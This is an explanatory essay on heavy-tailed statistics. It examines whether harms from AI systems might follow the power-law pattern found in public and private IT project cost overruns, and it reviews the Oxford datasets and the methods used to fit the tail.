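# Do harms from AI follow the heavy-tailed pattern of public IT cost overruns?

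## Thin tails, heavy tails and what is being compared

A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's cost exceeds its budget. Researchers who studied the records of thousands of information technology (IT) projects found that most finish close to budget, while a minority cost several times their budget. Those extreme cases happen far more often than planners usually assume. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are IT systems too, and their failures can cause harm ranging from a wrong answer on a help page to a death. To find out whether these harms follow the same pattern as the overruns, we need to compare their probability distributions.

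A distribution describes how often a quantity takes each of its possible values. The mean is the average value. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the usual measure of spread. The tail is the part of the distribution with the rare, very large values.

Wealth has a much heavier tail than height. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists the tallest man on record at 272 cm and the shortest at 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The richest American in 2003 had 46 billion dollars, 46 million times as much as someone with a thousand. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the difference with two people picked at random. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, most likely each is about 2.05 metres tall. If their combined wealth is 36 million dollars, most likely one has nearly all of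 it and the other has about a thousand dollars.

Height is thin-tailed, meaning that values become negligibly rare very fast as they increase. If a group of people has an extreme total height, several of them must be unusually tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed (many authors write "fat-tailed"), so one enormous fortune can usually explain a group's extreme total wealth.

### Three distributions

The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is the standard thin-tailed case. It tends to appear where many small independent influences add up. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, its density (the relative likelihood of each value) is

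$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The tail of a normal distribution is thin because the density falls exponentially with the squared distance from the mean. The chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, and the chance of one more than six above is about one in a billion.

The thin-tailed planning model assumes that outcomes cluster closely around the estimate. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, call it the "normative model". For public IT projects, they write, it implies that actual costs should fall between 30 percent under budget and 25 percent over in 99.3 percent of cases.

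A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm is normal, which tends to happen where influences multiply instead of adding. Here μ and σ describe the logarithm:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{x\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \quad x>0$$

The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed, but its mean and variance are always finite. It behaves almost like a normal distribution when σ is small. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* warns that when σ is large, the lognormal can be mistaken for a distribution with a much heavier tail.

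The Pareto distribution, or power law, is the wilder thing. Its simplest description is the survival formula, which gives the chance that a value exceeds *x*:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a}, \quad x \ge x_0$$

The number x₀ is the smallest possible value, and *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail.

The three distributions differ in how much rarer events become as their size doubles. Under a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.3, values above 20 are 41 percent as common as values above 10, and the ratio is the same for every further doubling. Under a lognormal distribution with μ = 0 and σ = 1, values above 20 are about an eighth as common as values above 10, and values above 200 are about a thirty-fifth as common as values above 100. Under a normal distribution, values more than six standard deviations above the mean are less than a millionth as common as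 values more than three above it.

Real quantities rarely follow a power law over their whole range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman point out in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) that the law more often holds only above some minimum. In that case, x₀ denotes this minimum, called the threshold. Below it the data can have any shape, so a finding that IT overruns have a power-law tail implies nothing about the ordinary projects in the middle.

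### When the mean is infinite

The tail exponent *a* determines whether the mean and variance exist. The mean is the integral of each value times its density. The Pareto density falls as *x* to the power −(*a* + 1), so this product falls as *x* to the power −*a*, and its integral is finite only if *a* is greater than 1. The mean is then *a*x₀/(*a* − 1). The variance involves the square of each value, which adds one more power of *x*, so it is finite only if *a* is greater than 2.

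| Tail exponent *a* | Density exponent (*a* + 1) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | above 3 | finite | finite |
| above 1, up to 2 | above 2, up to 3 | finite | infinite |
| 1 or below | 2 or below | infinite | infinite |

Any actual list of losses has a finite average, even if the distribution it comes from has an infinite mean. Newman explains an infinite mean by imagining repeated samples, each with its own average. The averages never settle around one value, because every so often a sample contains one value large enough to swamp the rest. More data does not help, because the typical largest value among *n* draws grows as *n* to the power 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.8, ten times as many draws make the largest value about eighteen times as large, which pulls up the average. In the middle row of the table, the average does settle, slowly, but the standard deviation never does, so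 error margins based on it are useless.

One objection to infinite-mean models is that the world contains a finite amount of money and a finite number of people, so no loss can really have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept the premise but defend the models because they often fit the observed losses better than the alternatives do. An analyst can impose an upper bound, but the answer may then depend heavily on where the bound is set. It seems fair to read "infinite mean" as a practical warning that past averages are no guide to future ones, rather than as a literal forecast. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure a real dataset came from such a model.

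### Two conventions for one exponent

Published exponents come in two versions that differ by exactly 1. Some authors report *a*, the power in the survival formula, and others report *a* + 1, the power in the density. Many write α for whichever one they use, so the symbol alone does not identify the version.

The IT literature reports both density exponents and survival exponents. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports a density exponent of 2.3, which is equivalent to a survival exponent of 1.3 and implies a finite mean but infinite variance. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survival exponent of 1 or below, which implies that the mean is infinite too. The estimates are closer than a direct comparison of 2.3 and 1 would suggest, but only the 2022 estimate implies a finite mean.

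### A thousand draws

One set of 1,000 draws comes from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. A second set of 1,000 comes from a Pareto distribution with the same mean and a tail exponent of 1.3, which puts its minimum, x₀, at about 23. Each set adds up to 100,000 on average, and if all draws in a set were equal, each would supply 0.1 percent of the total.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* closely match this figure. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the largest draw is about 165, or 0.165 percent of the sum of all the draws, so it has little effect on the total.

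For the Pareto draws, the chance that all 1,000 stay below *x* is

$$\left(1-\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a}\right)^{1000}$$

Setting this to one half gives the median size of the largest draw, about 269 times x₀, or 6,200. The other 999 draws then add up to roughly 81,000, so the largest makes up about 7 percent of the total, some forty times its share in the normal case. This sample is typical, and in roughly one sample in ten a single draw makes up more than a fifth of the total. Newman's formula for the average size of the largest draw gives about 18,500, three times the median, because a few samples contain an extremely large draw that raises the average.

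The top 1 percent of draws hold about 1.5 percent of the total under the normal distribution and, in theory, about 35 percent under a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.3. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) gives the formula for the Pareto case, in which the theoretical share of the top fraction *q* is *q* to the power (*a* − 1)/*a*. Samples tend to fall short of this share. Taleb and Douady simulated the case *a* = 1.1, where the top 1 percent should hold 66 percent of the total, and found that samples of 1,000 showed 41 percent on average. The values that would make up the difference are so rare that most samples of that size miss them. A short record of a heavy-tailed risk therefore tends to make the risk look smaller than it is, which matters for a technology as young as AI.

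### An overrun is a ratio and a harm is an amount

The IT studies measure the cost ratio, which is the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, so a project that costs double its budget has a ratio of 2. The largest ratio in the 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues is about 280, from a small workflow project that was budgeted at 1,500 dollars and cost 425,000. A project that went from 100 million dollars to 150 million would have a ratio of only 1.5 but would exceed its budget by more than a hundred times as much money.

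Cost overruns are measured as the ratio of actual to planned cost, but harms such as wrongful arrests have no planned amount to compare against. They are measured in absolute amounts, such as money, injuries or deaths, which limits what we can infer about them from the exponent for overruns. Even within IT, the money lost on a project is its budget multiplied by the amount by which the cost ratio exceeds 1. If budgets and ratios were independent, the tail of the product would follow whichever of the two had the heavier tail. So a tail exponent of 1.3 for ratios need not be the exponent for dollars lost on IT projects, let alone for harm from AI.

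However, heavy tails also appear in absolute losses, which are not measured against a budget. Chen and Wang collect tail exponents that other researchers estimated for such losses: 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents, and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses at banks, such as those from fraud or failed systems.

Overruns and harms also fall on different people. The firm or agency that commissioned a project pays for its overrun, and when the sponsor is a government, taxpayers pay. The 2022 study counts costs only up to delivery and leaves out operation and maintenance. AI harm mostly begins after delivery, once the system is in use, and it often falls on people who had no part in the decision to build it, such as a pedestrian or someone whose benefits a faulty model cuts off. Sponsors have to enter overruns in their own accounts, but an outsider's loss is recorded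 only if somebody complains, sues or reports it.

Frequency is the number of incidents, and severity is the size of the harm in one incident. A tail exponent describes only severity. If the number of reported AI incidents doubles from one year to the next, incidents may have become more frequent or more of them may have been reported, but the tail could be heavier, lighter or unchanged.

IT projects are fairly easy to count separately because each has a budget and an end date. AI incidents are harder to divide up, especially in a correlated failure, where one fault causes harm in many places at once because they all depend on the same system. Suppose a faulty update makes a thousand hospitals each mishandle one patient. Depending on how an analyst counts, the same harm could be recorded as a thousand incidents of severity one, which looks thin-tailed, or as one incident of severity a thousand,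 which looks like the far end of a heavy tail.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that AI harms follow "the same" pattern as IT overruns could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is about the shape of the distribution: most AI incidents do little damage, and a few do so much that they make up a large part of the total. A lognormal distribution with a large σ would fit this description as well as a Pareto distribution would, so the claim could be true even if overruns, harms or both don't follow a power law. Testing it requires severity data for a reasonably complete set of incidents, including small ones.

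A stronger claim is that AI harm shares the mechanism of IT overruns, or their exponent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that extreme overruns come from chain reactions, in which trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it. A matching shape would not be enough to show that AI harm arises this way, because, as Newman notes, the conventional view is that many different mechanisms produce power laws. A matching exponent would not be enough either. Newman's density exponent for the populations of US cities is 2.30, almost the same as the figure for IT overruns, but that does not show that the two share a mechanism.

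The remaining claim is that the people responsible for AI systems underestimate the tail, as IT managers are said to. This claim is about beliefs, so it can be true or false whatever the distribution looks like. An insurer that expects rare disasters and caps its payouts has not underestimated a heavy tail, and a careless planner can underestimate even a thin one. Even for IT, the evidence is indirect. Budzier and Flyvbjerg state that most risk-management models assume a normal distribution, and according to the 2022 study, managers who assume this will grossly underestimate extreme overruns. But that study measured overruns, not what managers expected, and left how managers actually decide to future research. For AI, the evidence would have to come from the assumptions that developers, insurers and risk assessors make.

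## What records of IT projects show

The belief that IT projects routinely go wrong owes a lot to the *Chaos* reports, in which the Standish Group, a consultancy, described an industry in crisis. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) recounts how academics criticised these reports for opaque data and for samples skewed towards failures. Some of the academic work relied on questionnaires, but managers remember selectively, and a five-point scale cannot record that a project cost eighty times its budget. To study the tail of cost overruns, researchers need written records of each project's budget and final cost.

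Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, who study project management at Oxford, have collected records of IT projects for more than a decade. Most of the evidence on IT comes from three of their studies. *Overspend?* covers public projects, the 2022 article covers public and private ones, and *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares IT with 22 other types of project. The samples appear to overlap considerably, so it is safer to treat the studies as successive analyses of one growing database than as independent confirmations.

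### Public projects and the planning band

Budzier and Flyvbjerg collected data on 1,355 public IT projects for *Overspend?*, using freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, government auditors' reports, and documents that public bodies supplied. The average project lasted 35 months and cost about 130 million dollars, which the abstract gives as actual spending and the main text as the initial budget. They report that the typical project met its budget and took 24 percent longer than planned. But 18 percent of projects overran their budgets by more than 25 percent, and half of those cost at least 2.3 times their budgets.

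Budzier and Flyvbjerg call these projects "black swans", Taleb's term for rare, high-impact events that seem explainable only in hindsight. They compare the 18 percent figure with the thin-tailed planning model and its band from −30 to +25 percent. By their count, black swans were about fifty times as common as they would be under this model.

*Overspend?* attributes the band to "most risk-management models" but cites no standard, textbook or survey. The figure for the share of projects inside the band, 99.3 percent, is also the share of a normal distribution that falls inside the limits of a box plot, a common chart that marks unusually distant values as outliers. Budzier and Flyvbjerg may therefore have used the box-plot rule to work out the band, although they do not say so.

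In *Double Whammy*, a working paper on 1,471 projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg drew a similar band, from 30 percent under budget to 48 percent over. They found it by fitting a bell curve to the middle of the results and a power law to either side, all by hand. The band describes how projects turned out, so it isn't evidence of what anyone had planned for.

Flyvbjerg maintains that planners typically assume a bell curve, and he repeated this in a news item from the IT University of Copenhagen, *Flyvbjerg: IT projects lack sufficient risk assessment* (2022), but he cited no survey of planners in either place. The most concrete evidence is a footnote in the 2022 study, where Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that cost estimates typically included a contingency of at most 15 percent and that planners usually presented them as "most likely" cases. Planners who set aside 15 percent are not budgeting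 for costs to double, but they may still know that this happens, since a most likely figure does not show what they expect in the tail.

Older research on managers is mixed. *Double Whammy* cites March and Shapira (1987), who found that managers tend to ignore rare events. It also cites a 1980 experiment by Laughhunn and colleagues, in which 44 percent of managers became cautious once ruin was a possible outcome. The yardstick is therefore best treated as a simple statistical model rather than a documented belief among managers.

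### How unlikely a doubling would be

Taken literally, the model makes predictions that are easy to check. Suppose overruns follow a normal distribution with 99 percent of projects between −30 and +25 percent. The mean is then the midpoint, −2.5 percent, and each edge of the band lies 27.5 points away from it. Since 99 percent of a normal distribution lies within 2.576 standard deviations of its mean,

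$$\sigma = \frac{27.5}{2.576} \approx 10.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Half of the remaining 1 percent of projects lies above the band, so 0.5 percent, or about seven of 1,355 projects, should overrun by more than 25 percent. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's figure of 18 percent amounts to roughly 240 projects.

A project that doubles its budget has an overrun of 100 percent, which puts it 102.5 points above the mean:

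$$z = \frac{102.5}{10.7} \approx 9.6, \qquad P(Z > 9.6) \approx 4 \times 10^{-22}$$

More than one in ten IT projects in the 2022 sample doubled their budgets. If cost overruns followed a normal distribution, only about one project in 2.5 × 10²¹ would do so.

The exact probability means little, because raising the share of projects in the band from 99 to 99.3 percent makes a doubling nearly ninety times less likely. But any bell curve narrow enough to hold almost all projects in that band makes doublings practically impossible, and real projects often double their budgets.

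The cost ratios in the 2022 sample don't fit a normal distribution, even a wide one. They have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 8.5. A normal distribution with those values would give 42 percent of projects a negative cost, and the largest observed ratio, 280.4, would still lie about 33 standard deviations above the mean. This poor fit doesn't by itself show that the ratios follow a power law.

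### How many projects finish near budget?

The early studies offer weaker evidence for the other half of the usual story, that most projects finish close to budget. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg class 18 percent of projects as black swans, 31 percent as "normal projects", and 51 percent as "starved projects", which typically spent 75 percent less than their budgets. The typical project that met its budget is the median of the normal projects alone. Across the whole sample, severe underspending was more common than finishing near budget.

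*Double Whammy* reports very different proportions, with 77 percent of projects in the middle band, 17 percent above it, and only 6 percent more than 30 percent under budget. Different samples can hardly explain this. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) also used 1,471 projects and reports that public agencies ran 92 percent of them. That is about 1,355 projects, the size of the sample in *Overspend?*.

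One possible reason is how the researchers handled US federal budget forms, which supplied 1,180 of the 1,471 projects. They counted a federal project as finished once it had used 90 percent of its budget. Changing that rule slightly, or using a different year's budget as the baseline, could move many projects between "starved" and "normal". The two papers report similar shares of large overruns, 17 and 18 percent, so the finding about the upper tail seems more reliable than the finding about the middle.

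### Nearly five thousand cost ratios

The 2022 study has a larger sample and clearer counts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms, of which 29 agreed to share their records. Those 29 provided data on 2,739 projects at 872 firms, because some were software suppliers or consultancies with many clients. The researchers also used freedom of information requests to get records of 2,653 projects from 104 US government agencies, which must report estimated and actual costs to the White House's budget office. The full sample was 5,392 projects in 66 countries, all completed between 2002 and 2014. The researchers had both an estimate and a final cost for 4,677 of them.

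The median cost ratio was 1.0, so the middle project was on budget, and ratios around 1 were the most common. The mean was 1.8. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a correction that gives the underlying counts, reports that 1,870 projects (40 percent) went over budget and 495 (10.6 percent) cost more than twice their budget. The original article gave the latter share as 26.5 percent "of the observations", but that is the share of over-budget projects only.

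Splitting the sample by sector shows how little the averages can be trusted:

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with a cost ratio | 1,748 | 2,759 |
| Median budget, millions of dollars | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Median cost ratio | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mean cost ratio | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Largest cost ratio | 280.4 | 239.8 |

Public projects overran by an average of 110 percent and private ones by 40 percent. But the largest private overrun, relative to estimated cost, was on the 1,500-dollar workflow project. That project alone adds 16 percentage points to the average for the 1,748 private projects, or about two fifths of their average overrun. A few more projects like it would close much of the gap between the sectors. The two sectors' medians are almost the same, and the researchers found no significant difference between the tails of the federal projects and those from participating firms.

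Consultancy reports show a sharper contrast between public and private projects. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* reports that the average overrun is nearly three times higher in the public sector, which agrees with the means in the table. It also reports that nearly one in two public projects and about one in three private ones go over budget. McKinsey's *Mitigating risk in IT megaprojects*, citing joint research with Oxford, reports that public projects are "six times as likely" to overrun. These two comparisons of how often projects overrun cannot both be true of the same projects, since six times the private rate of one in three is 200 percent. Public projects may well do worse on average, but private projects have heavy-tailed overruns too.

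### IT against 22 other types of project

Large overruns also happen to dams, railways and power stations, so IT may not be special. To find out, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared 11,011 projects of 23 types in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, which appeared online in 2025. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, give the figures for each type in a sample of the same size. They measure every overrun in constant prices from the final decision to invest, so neither inflation nor an early, speculative estimate inflates it. Some of their results:

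| Type | Projects | Mean cost ratio | Over budget by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27.2% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37.3% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76.2% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52.0% |

Cost overruns of more than 50% are less common in IT than in 14 of the 22 other project types. But only four of the 22 have a higher mean overrun, so the IT projects that do overrun badly must overrun by a great deal.

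According to Percival's summary of the 2025 study in a newsletter on government transformation, about 41 percent of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. Among the IT projects that overran by more than 50 percent, however, the average overrun was 453 percent, the highest of any project type. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, published by strategy+business, quotes a similar earlier figure, 447 percent, from a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner.

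The 18.26 percent of IT projects with an average overrun of 453 percent add about 83 percentage points to the mean overrun for all IT projects, which is more than the entire mean of 73 percent. The other projects must therefore have come in around 12 percent under budget on average.

According to the study, IT is the only project type whose tail implies an infinite mean. Percival gives its tail exponent as 0.92. The other types have far smaller samples, though, which makes their tails hard to estimate. If one project in 500 ended in an extreme overrun, whatever its type, a sample of 41 solar farms would have a 92 percent chance of containing no such case, while 5,360 IT projects would contain about eleven. IT is probably still riskier than solar power, because few solar farms had even moderate overruns. Its rank relative to nuclear waste storage, which has a sample of 25 projects, is much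 less certain.

### Why IT might be different

Flyvbjerg and colleagues review four explanations from earlier research. IT is a young field with weaker standards than engineering. Software is intangible, so progress is hard to see and extra features are easy to agree to. Goals are often vague or keep changing. People resist new systems that disrupt their work. The researchers conclude that their data neither prove nor falsify any of the four.

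They add two explanations of their own. One is "think-fast" decision-making, in which sponsors rush into projects without proper preparation. The other is bespokeness, in which organisations build one-off systems instead of assembling standard parts. By contrast, a solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, so builders learn as they go and a fault in one panel doesn't affect the others.

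In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues test the second idea by comparing four highly modular project types (solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines) with the other 19. Only 8.3 percent of the modular projects overran by more than half, against 18.7 percent of the rest. However, the researchers had no measure of modularity. They noticed that the types with the lowest overruns looked modular and then classified the four lowest as highly modular, so the comparison was almost bound to favour that group.

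The older data on IT fit the idea poorly. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about a quarter of standard-software projects became black swans, compared with 18 percent of bespoke ones. This may be because standard software often needs heavy customisation. If so, buyers can't judge the risk well from the label "standard". The link with duration was clearer, with each additional year adding 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk.

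All six explanations are about why building a system costs more than planned, and they could apply to an AI project as much as to any other IT project. None of them, on its own, gives a reason to expect that a finished system will hurt people, or a way to predict how badly.

### What is missing from the records

Only 8 percent of the firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached for the 2022 study took part, and the researchers accepted data only from firms that formally tracked their costs. They argue that such firms probably manage projects better than average, so overruns in general may be worse than those in the sample. That seems plausible for the average overrun. The tail is harder to judge because its shape depends on a few extreme projects, and nobody knows whether the other 338 firms had more or fewer of them.

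Terminated projects are also missing, because organisations rarely record a final cost for them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that including them would make the data "worse not better", since organisations cancel projects that are in serious trouble. But the cost ratios might not be worse, because a sponsor who cancels early may have spent less than the full budget, giving a ratio below 1 even though all the money was wasted.

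A cost overrun can understate the loss when a project is abandoned. In 1996 two British organisations, the Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters, awarded a billion-pound contract for a system to change how 17 million people received their benefits. Budzier and Flyvbjerg recount that the organisations abandoned it three years later, with the software unfinished, a billion pounds spent and a forecast overrun of 30 percent. That overrun would give an unremarkable cost ratio of about 1.3, but the organisations had lost far more than 30 percent of the project's value.

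Cost ratios also leave out damage to the rest of an organisation. Flyvbjerg and Budzier open their 2011 article with the clothing company Levi Strauss, which planned to spend less than 5 million dollars on replacing its mix of computer systems. During the switchover, the company could not fill orders and had to close its three US distribution centres for a week. It took a charge of 192.5 million dollars against earnings. The article calls this a classic black swan. Much of the damage was to the company's business, and a ratio of final to estimated project cost would not include lost orders.

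The same article mentions a German truck-toll system whose troubles cost the government more than 10 billion dollars in lost revenue, by one estimate. Losses like this, from systems that fail in use or arrive too late for the people who depend on them, resemble AI harm more closely than overruns do. But the authors picked a few well-known disasters as illustrations. Without a count of the systems that caused no such losses, these cases can't show how the losses are distributed.

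The records are also getting old. The 2022 sample ends in 2014 and does not distinguish agile projects, which deliver software in short cycles, from those that follow one long plan. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of overruns over the 13 years covered. That is some reason to think the pattern lasts, but development methods have changed a great deal since.

Nearly all these figures come from one team, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who in their 2026 paper ask other researchers to test their theory on more and better data. *Double Whammy* describes independent work by Eveleens and Verhoef (2009), who obtained the project records of several organisations. In one, with 867 projects, the median project came in 38 percent under its forecast, while the average overrun was 286 percent. In another, the median was 2 percent under and the average 16 percent over. The first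 result is as lopsided as anything in the Oxford data. The second suggests that some organisations have a much milder tail, or that this one had not yet had its worst project.

### Are these megaprojects?

Reports on overruns often refer to IT "megaprojects". McKinsey uses the word for any IT project with a budget above 15 million dollars, while in construction it usually means a billion or more. Most projects in the 2022 sample were far smaller than either threshold, with a median budget of 0.7 million dollars and a mean of 6.6 million. The largest budget was 593.5 million, but at least three projects ended up costing a billion or more.

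Projects in the earlier samples look bigger only when judged by their average budgets. In *Double Whammy* the average budget was 122 million dollars but the median was 3.3 million, and the median in *Overspend?* is probably also far below its average of 130 million. The records therefore mainly describe ordinary IT work of the kind a medium-sized company or agency might commission several times a year. For large projects alone, McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* reports an average overrun of 45 percent on budgets above 15 million dollars. That is lower than the 80 percent average in the 2022 sample, perhaps because a tiny budget is easier to exceed many times over. Larger projects still seem to have the tail, however. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues split their sample into thirds by budget, all three had similar tails.

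The few largest projects matter much more in absolute amounts, which are the right measure for a comparison with AI harm. The projects in the 2022 sample cost 56.5 billion dollars in total. One private project cost 8.7 billion, about 15 percent of that. No private project in the sample had a budget above 216 million, so this one must have cost at least forty times its estimate, if the records include an estimate for it. It accounts for about 60 percent of the total cost of the private projects, and without it their average cost would fall from 12.5 million dollars to 5 million.

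## Whether IT overruns really follow a power law

Extreme overruns are far too common for a normal distribution, but that doesn't establish which distribution they follow. In 2022 Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that it was a power law. If they are right, we can extend the formula to calculate the odds of an overrun larger than any on record, but such calculations could be badly wrong if the tail only resembles a power law over the observed range.

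Analysts have traditionally looked for power laws by plotting data on logarithmic axes, where the survival formula becomes a straight line with slope −*a*, and judging by eye whether the data follow a line. Clauset and colleagues showed that this method easily misleads. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution and an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks by a constant factor for each fixed increase in *x*. All three samples looked roughly straight. They therefore proposed a more formal procedure, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues applied to the cost ratios of 4,677 IT projects.

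### Estimating the exponent

Suppose *n* projects have cost ratios x₁ to xₙ above a threshold x₀. If these ratios follow a power law, the likelihood of a given exponent is the product of the densities it assigns to all the ratios. The logarithm of this product is

$$L(a) = n\ln a - n\ln x_0 - (a+1)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_0}$$

The best estimate is the value of *a* that makes *L* largest. Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives

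$$\hat a = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln (x_i/x_0)}$$

The estimated exponent is 1 divided by the average logarithm of the ratios, after each ratio is divided by the threshold. A heavier tail makes that average larger and the exponent smaller.

The same function shows how precise the estimate is. Its second derivative is −*n*/*a*², which measures how sharply *L* peaks. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of that sharpness:

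$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\hat a}{\sqrt n}$$

Flyvbjerg and colleagues began with a threshold of 1.0, which includes all 1,870 projects that went over budget. They found a density exponent of 3.2, which is equivalent to a tail exponent of 2.2.

### Choosing where the tail begins

If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary projects that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit discards usable data. Under the procedure, analysts try every candidate threshold, re-estimate the exponent each time and measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and the observed one. They then choose the threshold with the smallest gap, which is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

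For the IT projects, the best threshold was 2.0, or double the budget. At that threshold, the density exponent was 2.3, so the tail exponent was 1.3. With 495 projects above the threshold, the standard error is 1.3/√495, or 0.058, which matches the published figure.

This formula treats the threshold as known, but the researchers had estimated it from the same data. To include that uncertainty, they drew 5,000 new samples at random from the real projects and repeated the whole fit on each one, a method called bootstrapping. The density exponent averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20, more than three times the standard error from the formula. The threshold averaged 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.22, and the number of projects in the tail averaged 791 with a standard deviation of 485.

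The bootstrap average, plus or minus two standard deviations, gives a tail exponent between 0.95 and 1.75. The variance is infinite for exponents below 2, so it is fairly safe to conclude that it is infinite here. The mean is infinite only for exponents of 1 or less, so on these data it could be finite or infinite.

The fit also predicts how many projects should exceed any given ratio. For ten times the budget, the number is

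$$495 \times \left(\frac{10}{2}\right)^{-1.3} \approx 61$$

That is 1.3 percent of the 4,677 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the data beyond this level lie above the fitted line, so the real number is higher.

This excess suggests that one exponent does not describe the whole tail. The exponent generally fell as the researchers raised the threshold, and it was below 1 for thresholds between 7.1 and 18.8. They concluded that the average cost overrun for IT projects "does not exist".

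That conclusion seems too strong. Whether a mean is infinite depends on the tail at ever larger values, and the estimated exponent was no longer below 1 for thresholds above 18.8. Those estimates also rest on few projects. With 100 projects in the tail, an exponent near 1 has a standard error of 0.1, so 0.95 and 1.05 are hard to tell apart. The choice of threshold may also explain part of the gap between the 2022 exponent and the value of 1 or below that Flyvbjerg and colleagues later reported.

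### Testing the fit

Fitting a power law to any set of numbers above a threshold gives an exponent, whether or not the numbers follow a power law. To test whether a power law was plausible, the researchers generated artificial datasets that followed the fitted power law above the threshold, and fitted a new power law to each. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that were further from their own fitted power law than the real data were from theirs. Clauset and colleagues advise rejecting the power law if this share is 0.1 or less.

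The IT data passed the goodness-of-fit test, with p = 0.27 using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and p = 0.18 using the Anderson–Darling distance, which gives more weight to the tails. The first result means that about a quarter of the datasets that followed a power law fit one less well than the IT data did.

Data from other distributions can also pass the test, so passing doesn't prove that a power law is right. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of up to 100 values from lognormal and exponential distributions passed on average. The IT tail has about five times that many values, so its passing is stronger evidence for a power law.

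The same authors also tested 24 real datasets that others had suspected of following power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. Seventeen passed, but the power law fit well with no plausible alternative in only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal only for the sizes of files sent over the web.

### Power law against lognormal

By that standard, the 2022 result is unusually decisive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also fitted a lognormal distribution and compared it with the power law using Vuong's test. The test adds up how much more likely each observed ratio is under one distribution than under the other, then divides the total by the size of fluctuation expected by chance. The result was 3.55 in favour of the power law (p < 0.001).

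Comparing the two formulas requires the same threshold for both, and the researchers used 1.0, although 2.0 suited the power law best. Of the 1,870 projects above 1.0, 1,375 cost no more than double their budgets, so moderate overruns largely decided the result. At this threshold, the power law has a tail exponent of 2.2 and predicts only about 12 projects above ten times budget, a fifth of what it predicts when fitted at 2.0. The lognormal predicts between 14 and 19, depending on whether its curve is cut off at 1. Both formulas badly underestimate the number of extreme overruns, so finding that one formula fits better reveals little about the tail.

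The published parameters are also inconsistent. If both curves were maximum-likelihood fits to the same projects, they would imply the same average logarithm of the cost ratio. The power law implies 0.45, while the lognormal implies 0.56, or 0.83 if it is restricted to ratios above 1. At least one curve is apparently not the maximum-likelihood fit to those 1,870 projects.

A separate test provides better evidence against the lognormal. The researchers fitted a threshold specifically for the lognormal, which came out at 10.0, and the distribution failed the test there with p = 0.02 and p = 0.03. But when they bootstrapped this fit, the tail contained only about 100 projects on average and the parameters varied greatly. μ averaged −11.95, with a standard deviation of 17.18, and σ averaged 3.42.

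A lognormal with such extreme parameters is almost a power law. At any value *x*, its density falls as steeply as that of a power law with tail exponent

$$\frac{\ln x - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

With the average bootstrap values, this is 1.2 at ten times budget and 1.4 at a hundred times, slightly below and slightly above the fitted 1.3. Telling the two curves apart would require data on far more than a hundred projects.

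### Tiny budgets and mixed projects

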